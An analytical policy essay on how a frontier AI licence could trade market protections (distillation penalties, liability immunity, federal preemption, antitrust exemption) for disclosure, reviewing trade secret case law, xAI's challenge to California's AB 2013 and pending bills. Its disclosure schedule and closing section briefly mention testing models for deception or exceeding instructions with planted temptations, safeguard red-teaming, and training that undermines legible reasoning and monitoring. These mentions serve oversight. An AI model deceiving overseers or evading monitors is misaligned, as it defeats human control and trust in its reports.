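Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down by two votes to one. Musser reports that this is the only time a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets, and that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a secret is automatically a taking because it destroys the secret's value. The other would have kept that rule for land and instead applied the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case, which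 weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Because the two judges did not agree on a reason, the decision is a poor guide to which other laws would fail.

Massachusetts had also offered the companies very little in return. They already sold cigarettes there lawfully, and the law let them continue selling but gave them neither exclusivity nor payment.

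The Supreme Court made that sort of offer harder to defend in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme to keep prices up required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The government cited *Monsanto* and argued that growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that raisins are "a healthy snack", not "dangerous pesticides", and that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can offer in exchange for a constitutional right.

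*Horne* left *Monsanto* in place for hazardous products whose makers must disclose the hazard, and a model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* than the raisins in *Horne*. But tobacco is hazardous too, and its makers won their challenge to Massachusetts's disclosure law. A frontier licence would be legally safer if it gave developers more than permission to keep selling and required only information connected to the danger.

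That connection also matters under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits a government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. For building permits, the Supreme Court requires a condition to be related to the harm the building would do and roughly proportionate to it. Musser notes that some scholars think the doctrine forbids a licence that requires a company to give up its trade secrets, while others think a company has no claim if nobody promised it secrecy. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court wrote that licences conditioned on reasonable safety inspections should meet these requirements without difficulty, citing pesticides, drugs and nuclear material as examples. This is good support for inspecting an AI developer's offices, but much weaker support for publishing what the inspectors find.

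The Supreme Court may get a chance to say more in a challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain certain price increases to the state. According to the ruling that the industry group PhRMA (2026) attached to its petition, the state may not post anything marked as a trade secret unless disclosure is in the public interest. FindLaw reports that a district court ruled for the companies, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the law. Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026) reports PhRMA's complaint that the Ninth Circuit treated companies in a highly regulated industry as having no right to expect secrecy.

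In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views, which usually means they are seriously considering a case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, likens Oregon's law to corporate espionage, which is an overstatement because the state keeps marked trade secrets confidential by default. Morgan also notes that xAI filed a brief supporting the drug companies. xAI has good reason to care about the case, because if the Ninth Circuit's reasoning stands, each new AI law will weaken AI developers' own claims by giving them less reason to expect secrecy.

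### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or computer-generated data. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. It also sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) therefore expects the attorney general to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

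On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta. The next day it posted a brief summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would reveal some. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue.

In its complaint, quoted by Simpson (2026) in *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It made both of the arguments that had divided the judges in *Philip Morris*, claiming that disclosure would automatically take its property and that it would fail the *Penn Central* test. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary would reveal a real secret. A developer with a new rule for filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

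xAI has a better argument about older models. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, and a developer cannot go back and decide not to release them. *Monsanto* answers this only in part. The Court did find no taking of studies from before 1972, when the law promised nothing, but Monsanto had chosen to give those studies to the government. xAI had built its datasets without submitting them to anyone.

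Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). He let the suit proceed because California would not rule out acting against the company. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. xAI could still supply those details without giving them to competitors, because courts can seal sensitive evidence.

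xAI came closer with its claim that California was forcing it to speak. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, and courts use three main tests for laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and a close fit between that interest and the law, and most laws fail. An intermediate test, from a case called *Central Hudson*, asks whether a rule on commercial speech directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, applies when a business must state purely factual and uncontroversial information. The rule then has only to be reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome.

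Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, and he applied the intermediate test. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. There was not yet enough evidence to tell whether California was asking for more than necessary. He was unpersuaded by xAI's complaint that the law was too vague, since the company had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own filing.

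On appeal, xAI dismissed the state's interest as "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). It also argued that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and wants the court to use the lenient test. It notes that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients at a hearing in February. The comparison helps California's speech argument, because courts have long accepted ingredient labels, but it also helps xAI's takings claim, because the Massachusetts law that failed was about ingredients. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, also supports California. Its brief, described in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed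 review of laws that give people accurate information about products.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal is over. The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so either ruling will leave the main constitutional claims open.

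### Facts are easier to require than opinions

Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that two other requirements, to report the emissions of suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violate the First Amendment. In 2024 the same court ruled against a law that made social media companies explain how they moderate certain controversial kinds of content, because it required them to reveal opinions on heated political questions.

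Hattingh argues that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are less vulnerable to takings claims than AB 2013, because they exempt trade secrets and aim to prevent mass deaths. That seems right, but exempting trade secrets does not protect a law from a speech claim. A frontier developer's risk assessments contain many judgements about the future, and after the climate ruling, a duty to publish predictions of catastrophic risk looks more vulnerable to such a claim than a duty to publish test results.

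Bernal's reasoning may also be a poor fit for such reports. He treated AB 2013 as a rule on commercial speech because the summaries inform customers, but a report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon matters mostly to people who may never use the model. Judges may still hesitate to accept xAI's broader theory because, as Sokhansanj warns, it would threaten ordinary disclosure rules on finance, health and the environment.

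Reports that go only to a regulator are probably safer. Bernal drew on the Ninth Circuit's Oregon decision, which distinguishes duties to report to the government from duties to address the public directly. Duties to address the public generally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

### Drafting a licence to survive a lawsuit

A legislature that wanted trade secrets from frontier developers would first have to decide what to promise about confidentiality. Under *Monsanto*, breaking a promise of permanent secrecy is expensive. Musser suggests that a licensing law can decline to make that promise, though how much this protects the government is unsettled. A more precise rule would be better for both sides. For example, the regulator could keep a training method secret for three years, then publish it only if a stated public need outweighed the harm to the developer and to security.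 The developer would know the terms before applying, as Monsanto did after 1978.

New duties should apply to models that developers submit after the law passes. If legislators also want to cover models already on sale, they could set a date by which each developer must register a model or withdraw it. That turns a retroactive duty into a choice about future sales, which is much easier to defend. A deadline works poorly for models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people already have.

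The law should also provide a way to claim compensation. A court struck down the Massachusetts law partly because it lacked one, whereas the Supreme Court accepted arbitration as the first step in *Monsanto*. Musser thinks an arbitration procedure makes a court less likely to strike down the whole statute or to second-guess the price in an individual case. States need to write such a procedure into their own laws, because the federal courts' existing procedure for compensation covers claims against the United States, not against states such as California.

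Pesticide arbitration would be only a partial model for compensating AI developers. A pesticide arbitrator values a known set of studies, and the rival who uses them pays. If a regulator published a frontier developer's training method, anyone could use it, so no single rival would owe the money and the government would have to pay. The sum would also be much harder to estimate, since it would depend on how long the method would otherwise have stayed secret and how much profit it would have brought.

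The easiest precaution is to have developers give information to the regulator first, and to decide separately whether to publish it. A developer whose method stays in a secure government office still has its trade secret, so it would struggle to show that the government had destroyed its property. Before publishing anything, the regulator could give the developer notice and time to object. Hattingh also argues, in xAI's favour, that disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest behind AB 2013.

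### Treaties and European law

TRIPS, the trade treaty that sets the 20-year minimum for patents, also has a rule on test data. Article 39.3 applies when a government requires companies to submit undisclosed data before they can sell drugs or farm chemicals that contain new chemical entities. If the data took considerable effort to produce, the government must protect them against "unfair commercial use". It must also keep them confidential, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government takes steps to prevent that unfair use. Countries disagree about whether this requires a fixed period of exclusivity or only a ban on dishonest copying. Either way, the article does not cover AI models, so it does not require governments to give frontier developers data exclusivity.

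Some newer trade agreements address software directly. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from demanding source code from another member's companies as a condition of sale. A regulator can still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. A licence that routinely collected source code from Canadian developers might break this rule.

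The European Union relies more on proportionality than on compensation. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, including intellectual property, but lets legislators regulate its use as far as the general interest requires. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place laws that make companies disclose secrets to authorities or to the public for reasons of public interest. In 2019 an EU court overturned the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to release parts of pesticide companies' unpublished studies on glyphosate, a weedkiller. The court held that the public's interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Since 2021 the authority has routinely published the studies behind new applications, except for details it accepts as confidential.

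## What protection could a frontier licence offer?

A frontier licence would be on firmer legal ground in the United States if it gave developers something beyond permission to keep selling. It could offer a new exclusive right in models or their outputs, action against distillation, exclusivity over safety data, immunity from lawsuits, one federal rule in place of state laws, or an exemption from antitrust law. Members of Congress have introduced bills that contain four of these, but none of the bills discussed here would create a new exclusive right in AI models or exclusivity over safety data. Any bill not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

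### How much is a longer lead worth?

Some of these protections would make a developer's lead over its rivals last longer, so their value depends on how long the lead would last without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model earns its developer a premium of $1 billion a month, meaning profit it makes only because no rival sells anything as good. If rivals catch up after three months, the premium totals $3 billion. A protection that held back every rival for three more months would double that.

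Three months is a realistic lead over some competitors. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) cites a 2025 estimate that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months.

| What happens | Length of lead | Total premium | Value of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has no protection | 3 months | $3 billion | – |
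| Protection delays every rival by three months | 6 months | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Protection delays copiers, but a rival with its own methods catches up after four months | 4 months | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Protection delays copiers, but a rival with its own methods catches up after three months | 3 months | $3 billion | Nothing |
| Protection delays every rival by three months, but the developer's disclosures help them catch up a month sooner | 5 months | $5 billion | $2 billion |

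One rival outside the protection is enough to end the premium. Protection against copying is therefore worth little to a developer whose closest competitors don't copy, even if it lasts as long as a patent. A developer would also do better to refuse the bargain if the required disclosures would shorten its lead by three months or more, which limits what the state can ask for.

In reality the premium would shrink gradually, and a developer might use its early profits to stay ahead with the next model. Much of the extra $3 billion would also come from customers, who would wait longer for a competing product.

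### A new exclusive right in models or outputs

Congress could create a property right in model weights that let the owner sue anyone who copied them or ran a copy. Trade secret law already covers most thefts, but it stops protecting the weights once somebody posts them online. The new right would still let the owner keep reputable companies from hosting the leaked model. It wouldn't stop criminals or foreign governments, or delay a rival that had trained its own model. In the illustration, the right would be worth nothing unless the weights leaked.

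A right in outputs would go further, because a developer could object whenever somebody trained another model on its model's answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues against any such right. American copyright protects AI-generated text only if a human contributed enough to it, so the new right would let developers control what other people do with text that the developers did not write. For instance, a company that used a chatbot to draft its technical manuals might need the developer's permission before letting anyone train a model on them.

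He also thinks the right would be unfair. Frontier developers built their models from published human knowledge, open-source software and other people's research, and they use their customers' conversations to improve them. If the law let developers learn from everyone but stopped others from learning from their models, it would concentrate AI in even fewer companies. This is a strong argument against a general right in outputs, but a much weaker one against a rule aimed at people who open thousands of accounts under false names. Sokhansanj himself wants the government to act against those people.

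### Protection against distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to possible answers. When predicting the next word in a sentence, for example, the teacher might give one word a probability of 70% and another 20%. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the right answer alone. Today the term also covers sending a frontier model many questions and training another model on its replies. A distiller can also have the frontier model grade the student's attempts at a task, then use the grades to train the student.

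Distillation is routine among AI companies. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The recent dispute is about the scale and methods of distillation by Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three of them had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 700 per account, which may not look suspicious until someone connects the accounts. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that federal investigations had also found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a user is.

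It is less clear how much distillation helps. Sokhansanj points out that Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models. But Anthropic could count only traffic to its own models, and DeepSeek may have distilled more from another company's. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024.

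Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier ModelForum, an industry group. He said distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The forum's members would gain from protection, and better Chinese research could also have narrowed the lead. Sokhansanj's proposal that a federal testing centre measure distillation's effect is sensible, because the value of any protection depends on the size of that effect.

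Existing law gives developers limited help against distillers. A distiller receives the same kind of answers as any paying customer, so Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim would very probably fail. Breaking a developer's terms of service is usually only a breach of contract. But a distiller that uses false identities to regain access after the developer cuts it off may violate the federal law against computer hacking.

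The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would add government penalties. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised use of a closed American model to build or improve another model. The attacker must have evaded access controls, used fraudulent credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer this purpose from the number, pattern and timing of the questions sent to the model. They would publish a list of foreign attackers and vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze the attackers' American assets.

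The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In August, four senators from both parties introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or S. 5252 (U.S. Senate, 2026), which states its purpose in almost the same words. Congress may not pass either bill this session. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists three export-control bills that leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, and all three are about chips and the machines that make them.

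The distillation bills do not require developers to disclose anything in return for protection. Under H.R. 8283, a developer can choose to tell the Commerce Department about attacks, and the government may not publish the developer's confidential information without permission. The official purpose of S. 5252 refers only to stopping foreign adversaries.

A frontier licence could make this help conditional on disclosure, but the threat to withhold it would not be very credible. The government wants to stop foreign distillation for its own reasons, and leaving an uncooperative developer undefended would let China copy that developer's capabilities.

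H.R. 8283 also applies only to foreign companies, so an American rival could keep distilling or, more importantly, develop an equally good model independently. If that rival would have caught up within three months anyway, the bill adds nothing to the premium. IAPS wants Congress to strengthen the bill by treating distillation attacks as trade secret theft, which would make further sanctions available. Sokhansanj warns against this because private companies could later use the same theory against one another.

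Developers can also protect themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a model's conversation history, which makes its reasoning harder to extract. By then the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

### Exclusivity over safety data

Data exclusivity delays a rival by the term of exclusivity or the time the rival needs to produce its own data, whichever is shorter. If a drug's trials take six years and exclusivity lasts five, the delay is five years.

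Suppose instead that a frontier developer received five years of exclusivity over safety tests that a rival could repeat in two weeks for $2 million. The exclusivity would delay the rival by two weeks, which would be worth about $500 million at $1 billion a month. But the rival has to test its own model in any case, and if it ran the tests while finishing the model, there would be no delay and the protection would be worth nothing.

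Exclusivity would be worth more when two companies offer the same weights. If one company released an open-weight model and another sold access to it, the second could reasonably ask a regulator to rely on the first company's tests. A cost-sharing rule like the one for pesticides would repay the first company for expensive tests without keeping the second out of the market.

### Immunity from lawsuits

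Of these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, most clearly trades disclosure for protection. It is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025. It was to take effect that December, but Congress did not pass it.

The bill would protect AI developers when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence or similar authorisation, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement. "Developers" include companies of any size that train or modify a model, or merely sell one under their own name.

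Immunity would cover two kinds of error. One is an output that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm. The other is a failure to do something the product is claimed to do. If a model invented a drug dose and a doctor relied on it, the injured patient could not sue the developer for negligence, though the bill would not protect the doctor. If the patient had asked the chatbot directly, the developer would have no immunity. Immunity would also not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

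To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before it releases the product and keep them up to date. The model card describes the sources of the training data, how the developer tested the product, how well it performed, its limits and the safeguards against errors. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance for the people who rate its answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

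The bill allows redactions only in the specification. The developer may remove trade secrets unrelated to safety, but must publish a written reason for each removal at the same time. California's SB 53 is looser, since it lets developers remove trade secrets whether or not they concern safety. The bill requires developers to disclose more than marketing material, because guidance for human raters can be real know-how.

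The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product can fail. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update. The bill assigns no agency to check the documents. A court would examine them only after someone was hurt and sued, and the developer claimed immunity. The arrangement therefore costs little to administer but is a poor source of early warnings.

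The RISE Act would do little about the dangers that a frontier licence is meant to address. Someone who uses a model to attack a power grid is not a professional serving a client, so the developer would gain no immunity for the attack. The bill also does not cover what an attacker could do with the model.

SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. In return, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could qualify instead by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*).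 The state senate sent the bill back to committee in May 2026.

Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Gabriel Weil, who has helped legislators draft stricter liability bills, said developers would get almost total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. His criticism is fair, because the bill did not provide for enforcement of the safety plan, and a developer could be sued over an accident that injured 99 people but escape liability for one that injured 10,000.

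Immunity saves a developer the expected cost of the lawsuits it prevents, but it does not lengthen the developer's lead. If a developer faced a 1% chance each year of losing a $50 billion case, immunity from that case would be worth about $500 million a year. Injured people would bear that cost, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the accident that hurt them.

### One federal rule in place of state laws

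Developers have lobbied for years against a patchwork of state rules, and the White House supports them. Biometric Update reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, but should keep their general laws against fraud and those that protect consumers and children.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, combines a narrower override of state law with disclosure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. The clause targets California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

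Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and report serious incidents. Larger developers would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risk controls continuously, and give it access to unredacted records.

Replacing the three state laws with one federal law would save developers little paperwork, because the state laws already resemble each other closely. The federal duties would also be stricter, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The override would help developers more by protecting them from tougher state laws in future.

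Another clause, which limits federal power to suspend models, may be worth even more. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only with stated reasons, a time limit and a right to go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. In June 2026 the government's export controls on two Anthropic models lasted 18 days. If a developer lost $1 billion a month, a restriction of that length would cost it about $600 million. The clause would make such an episode less likely, though officials might still act on other legal grounds.

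Under the act, a developer that failed to publish its framework would pay a penalty but still be free of the state laws, so the override would not be a reward for disclosure. A disclosure bargain would protect only developers that had made the required disclosures, but that would mean keeping the state laws in force for everyone else.

The House bill remains in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In June, its two lead sponsors had circulated a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years. LawAI, a legal research group, called that draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers. The Senate draft from September would also replace state laws, but Stan reports that it would add a legal duty of care for AI companies, which would give developers'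 opponents a new ground for suing them.

### An antitrust safe harbour

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or on how much to sell. An agreement among frontier developers to postpone dangerous models could look like an illegal limit on output, even if its purpose was safety. Just Security reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and have not discussed how to counter it.

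In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Companies could share information about AI security risks and coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models under the bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill covers risks such as theft by China or Russia, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI.

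A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. It would need internal controls on the use of rivals' information, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could ask a court to stop abuses. The bill requires no public disclosure, although rivals and officials might learn more than they do now.

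The safe harbour would give each developer less to lose by disclosing a problem that called for a delay. In the illustration, a developer that holds back its model for an extra month of testing gives up $1 billion if its rivals still catch up on the original date. If its rivals also wait a month, it keeps its three-month lead.

| Bill | Main protection | What developers must disclose | Does a developer that fails to disclose lose the protection? |
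|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Public model card and specification | Yes, if it never publishes them; only in part if an update is late |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for very large harms | Public safety protocol and report | Yes |
| H.R. 8283 | Penalties for foreign distillers | Nothing | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act | Override of state frontier-safety laws | Public reports, audits and incident reports | No, it pays a penalty |
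| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Antitrust exemption | Notice to the Justice Department before a joint delay | Yes, for the joint delay |

### Would protection entrench the largest developers?

An antitrust exemption is the protection most open to this charge, because it lets the largest companies agree to hold back products. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public support for a policy is weak evidence of a secret deal. But customers lose something when competitors slow down together, and a court should be able to ask whether safety was the real reason.

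The July bill would leave that question open, since a company would have to prove its purpose. A Just Security article by people who helped develop the proposal argues that the exemption would also help small developers, because they do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have fewer lawyers to tell them what they may discuss. Small developers would probably benefit from sharing warnings, but a startup with one product and little cash can't sustain a joint delay for as long as Google can.

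Open-weight developers have a more basic complaint: they might be unable to get a licence at all. Nobel and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safeguards after release that an open-weight developer can't provide for copies that other people hold. If market protection came only with such a licence, these developers would lose both the protection and the right to release their models.

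The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as frontier models, and that no American alternative competes on price and performance. A licence that only closed models could obtain would make that gap harder to fill. But this does not justify exempting every open-weight model, because the committee also reported that anyone could strip the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars, a risk that regulators cannot ignore.

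Rules against distillation could also hurt small developers, many of which use it to train cheaper models. H.R. 8283 exempts American companies, and it excludes training that the teacher model's owner permits. But if Congress later extended the same definition to American companies, a frontier developer could make a competitor's training method an offence by changing its contract terms.

Size thresholds answer part of the charge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the audit and framework duties apply only to developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counted over three years. Continuous outside assessment starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These thresholds matter because compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. A $5 million bill is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million and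 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

If protection depends on holding a licence, developers below the size threshold for licensing would not receive that protection. A legislature could solve this by letting them opt in, with lighter disclosure duties.

A government could also choose protections that many companies can hold at once. Immunity, relief from state laws and an antitrust exemption don't stop a newcomer from selling an equally good model, whereas an exclusive right would. The RISE Act is open to developers of any size, but it would still favour companies that train their own models. A startup that sells a legal assistant built on another company's model counts as a developer, and it would have to describe training data that its supplier may refuse to reveal.

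## What could a licence require developers to disclose, and to whom?

In return for market protection, a frontier AI licence could require developers to disclose what went into a model, how it performed in tests, and how the company uses and guards it. An early proposal focused on models about to go on sale. Several proposals from 2026 focus instead on what happens inside the company, because developers use their strongest models there for weeks or months before releasing them.

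*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidential government database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. Those that didn't comply would pay a percentage of their turnover, and businesses would have to verify that a model was registered before using it. McKernon and colleagues deliberately left out licensing, so developers would have to file accurate information but would not need anyone's approval.

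The schedule below shows what a licence could add. It is an illustration, and no law or bill contains all of it.

| Disclosure | Question it answers | How to check it | When to update it | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How large is the training run? | Chip records, power bills | Before and after training | Regulator |
| Data sources | Could the model have learned dangerous or private material? | Samples, purchase records | With each new model or large addition of data | Regulator, with a public summary |
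| Architecture and training methods | Does the design make the model harder to monitor? | Interviews, code read on site | Before training and after a major change | Regulator |
| Capability tests | What harm could the model help someone do? | Outsiders repeat the tests | Before internal use, before release and after a major upgrade | Regulator and approved evaluators, with a public summary |
| Tests of safeguards | How hard is it to get past the protections? | Outsiders attack them | Before release and after a significant change | Regulator and approved evaluators, with a public summary |
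| Signs of misaligned behaviour | Does the model deceive people or exceed its instructions? | Planted temptations, activity logs | Every three months, or at once if serious | Regulator and approved evaluators, with a public summary |
| Internal use | What can the model reach, and who watches it? | Access records, inspections | Every three months, or within 14 days of a significant rise in risk | Regulator and approved evaluators, with a public summary |
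| Share of research done by AI | Is progress about to speed up? | Computing logs, samples of reviewed work | Every three months, or within four business days of a major change | Regulator, with a public summary on human oversight |
| Security measures | Could a thief or disloyal employee take the model? | Simulated break-ins | Every year and after a breach | Regulator |
| Incidents | What has already gone wrong? | Logs, whistleblowers, victims | Within days, with a fuller report later | Regulator first, then the public |
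| Model weights | Is the model in use the one that passed the tests? | A digital fingerprint of the file | With every new version | Nobody gets a copy, but approved evaluators can run the model |

### What went into the model

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is the easiest item to check. A regulator can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. McKernon and colleagues would accept a figure within 10% of an independent assessment. Deciding what to count is harder. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in runs that failed and had to restart. A licence could avoid much of this argument by requiring developers to report each amount separately.

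For training data, McKernon and colleagues wanted developers to report the number of tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model processes) and the types of data, chosen from a list. The list would include biological data and data on the toxicity of chemicals. An overseer worried about weapons would learn more from those two categories than from the total number of tokens. The registry would not have required developers to disclose their data sources at first, because they treat them as a competitive advantage and disclosing them can invite lawsuits. A regulator that keeps the sources confidential could reasonably ask for them.

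Members of Congress have proposed making more of this information public. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make developers publish the data sources, safety test results and known risks of models with more than 10 million monthly users. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that developers would disclose the computing power used to train and run the model. According to Capitol Releases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would decide which information goes to the public and which goes only to the commission. The bill has been in committee since March 2026.

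In September four senators announced their own transparency bill, which the FTC would also enforce. It would apply to "certain AI companies", according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). The same senators had written to eight companies in December 2025 about chatbots' risks to users, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Katie Britt, the senators compared system cards to nutrition labels and asked companies to keep publishing safety information as they monitor their models.

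A threshold based on monthly users makes sense for protecting consumers, but it would miss a dangerous model that only the developer's staff can use.

A model's architecture is harder to report usefully. The registry would have recorded the general type of design, the number and kinds of layers, and any major departures from standard designs, but not enough detail for anyone to copy the model. McKernon and colleagues recognised that regulators would struggle to verify these descriptions and that developers might keep them vague.

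A regulator could ask narrower, more useful questions, such as whether the model reasons in words that people can read and whether training rewarded or penalised that reasoning. Both affect how easily people can monitor the model, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS. They report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their written reasoning. A developer can answer these questions without handing over its training recipe.

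### What the model can do and how it behaves

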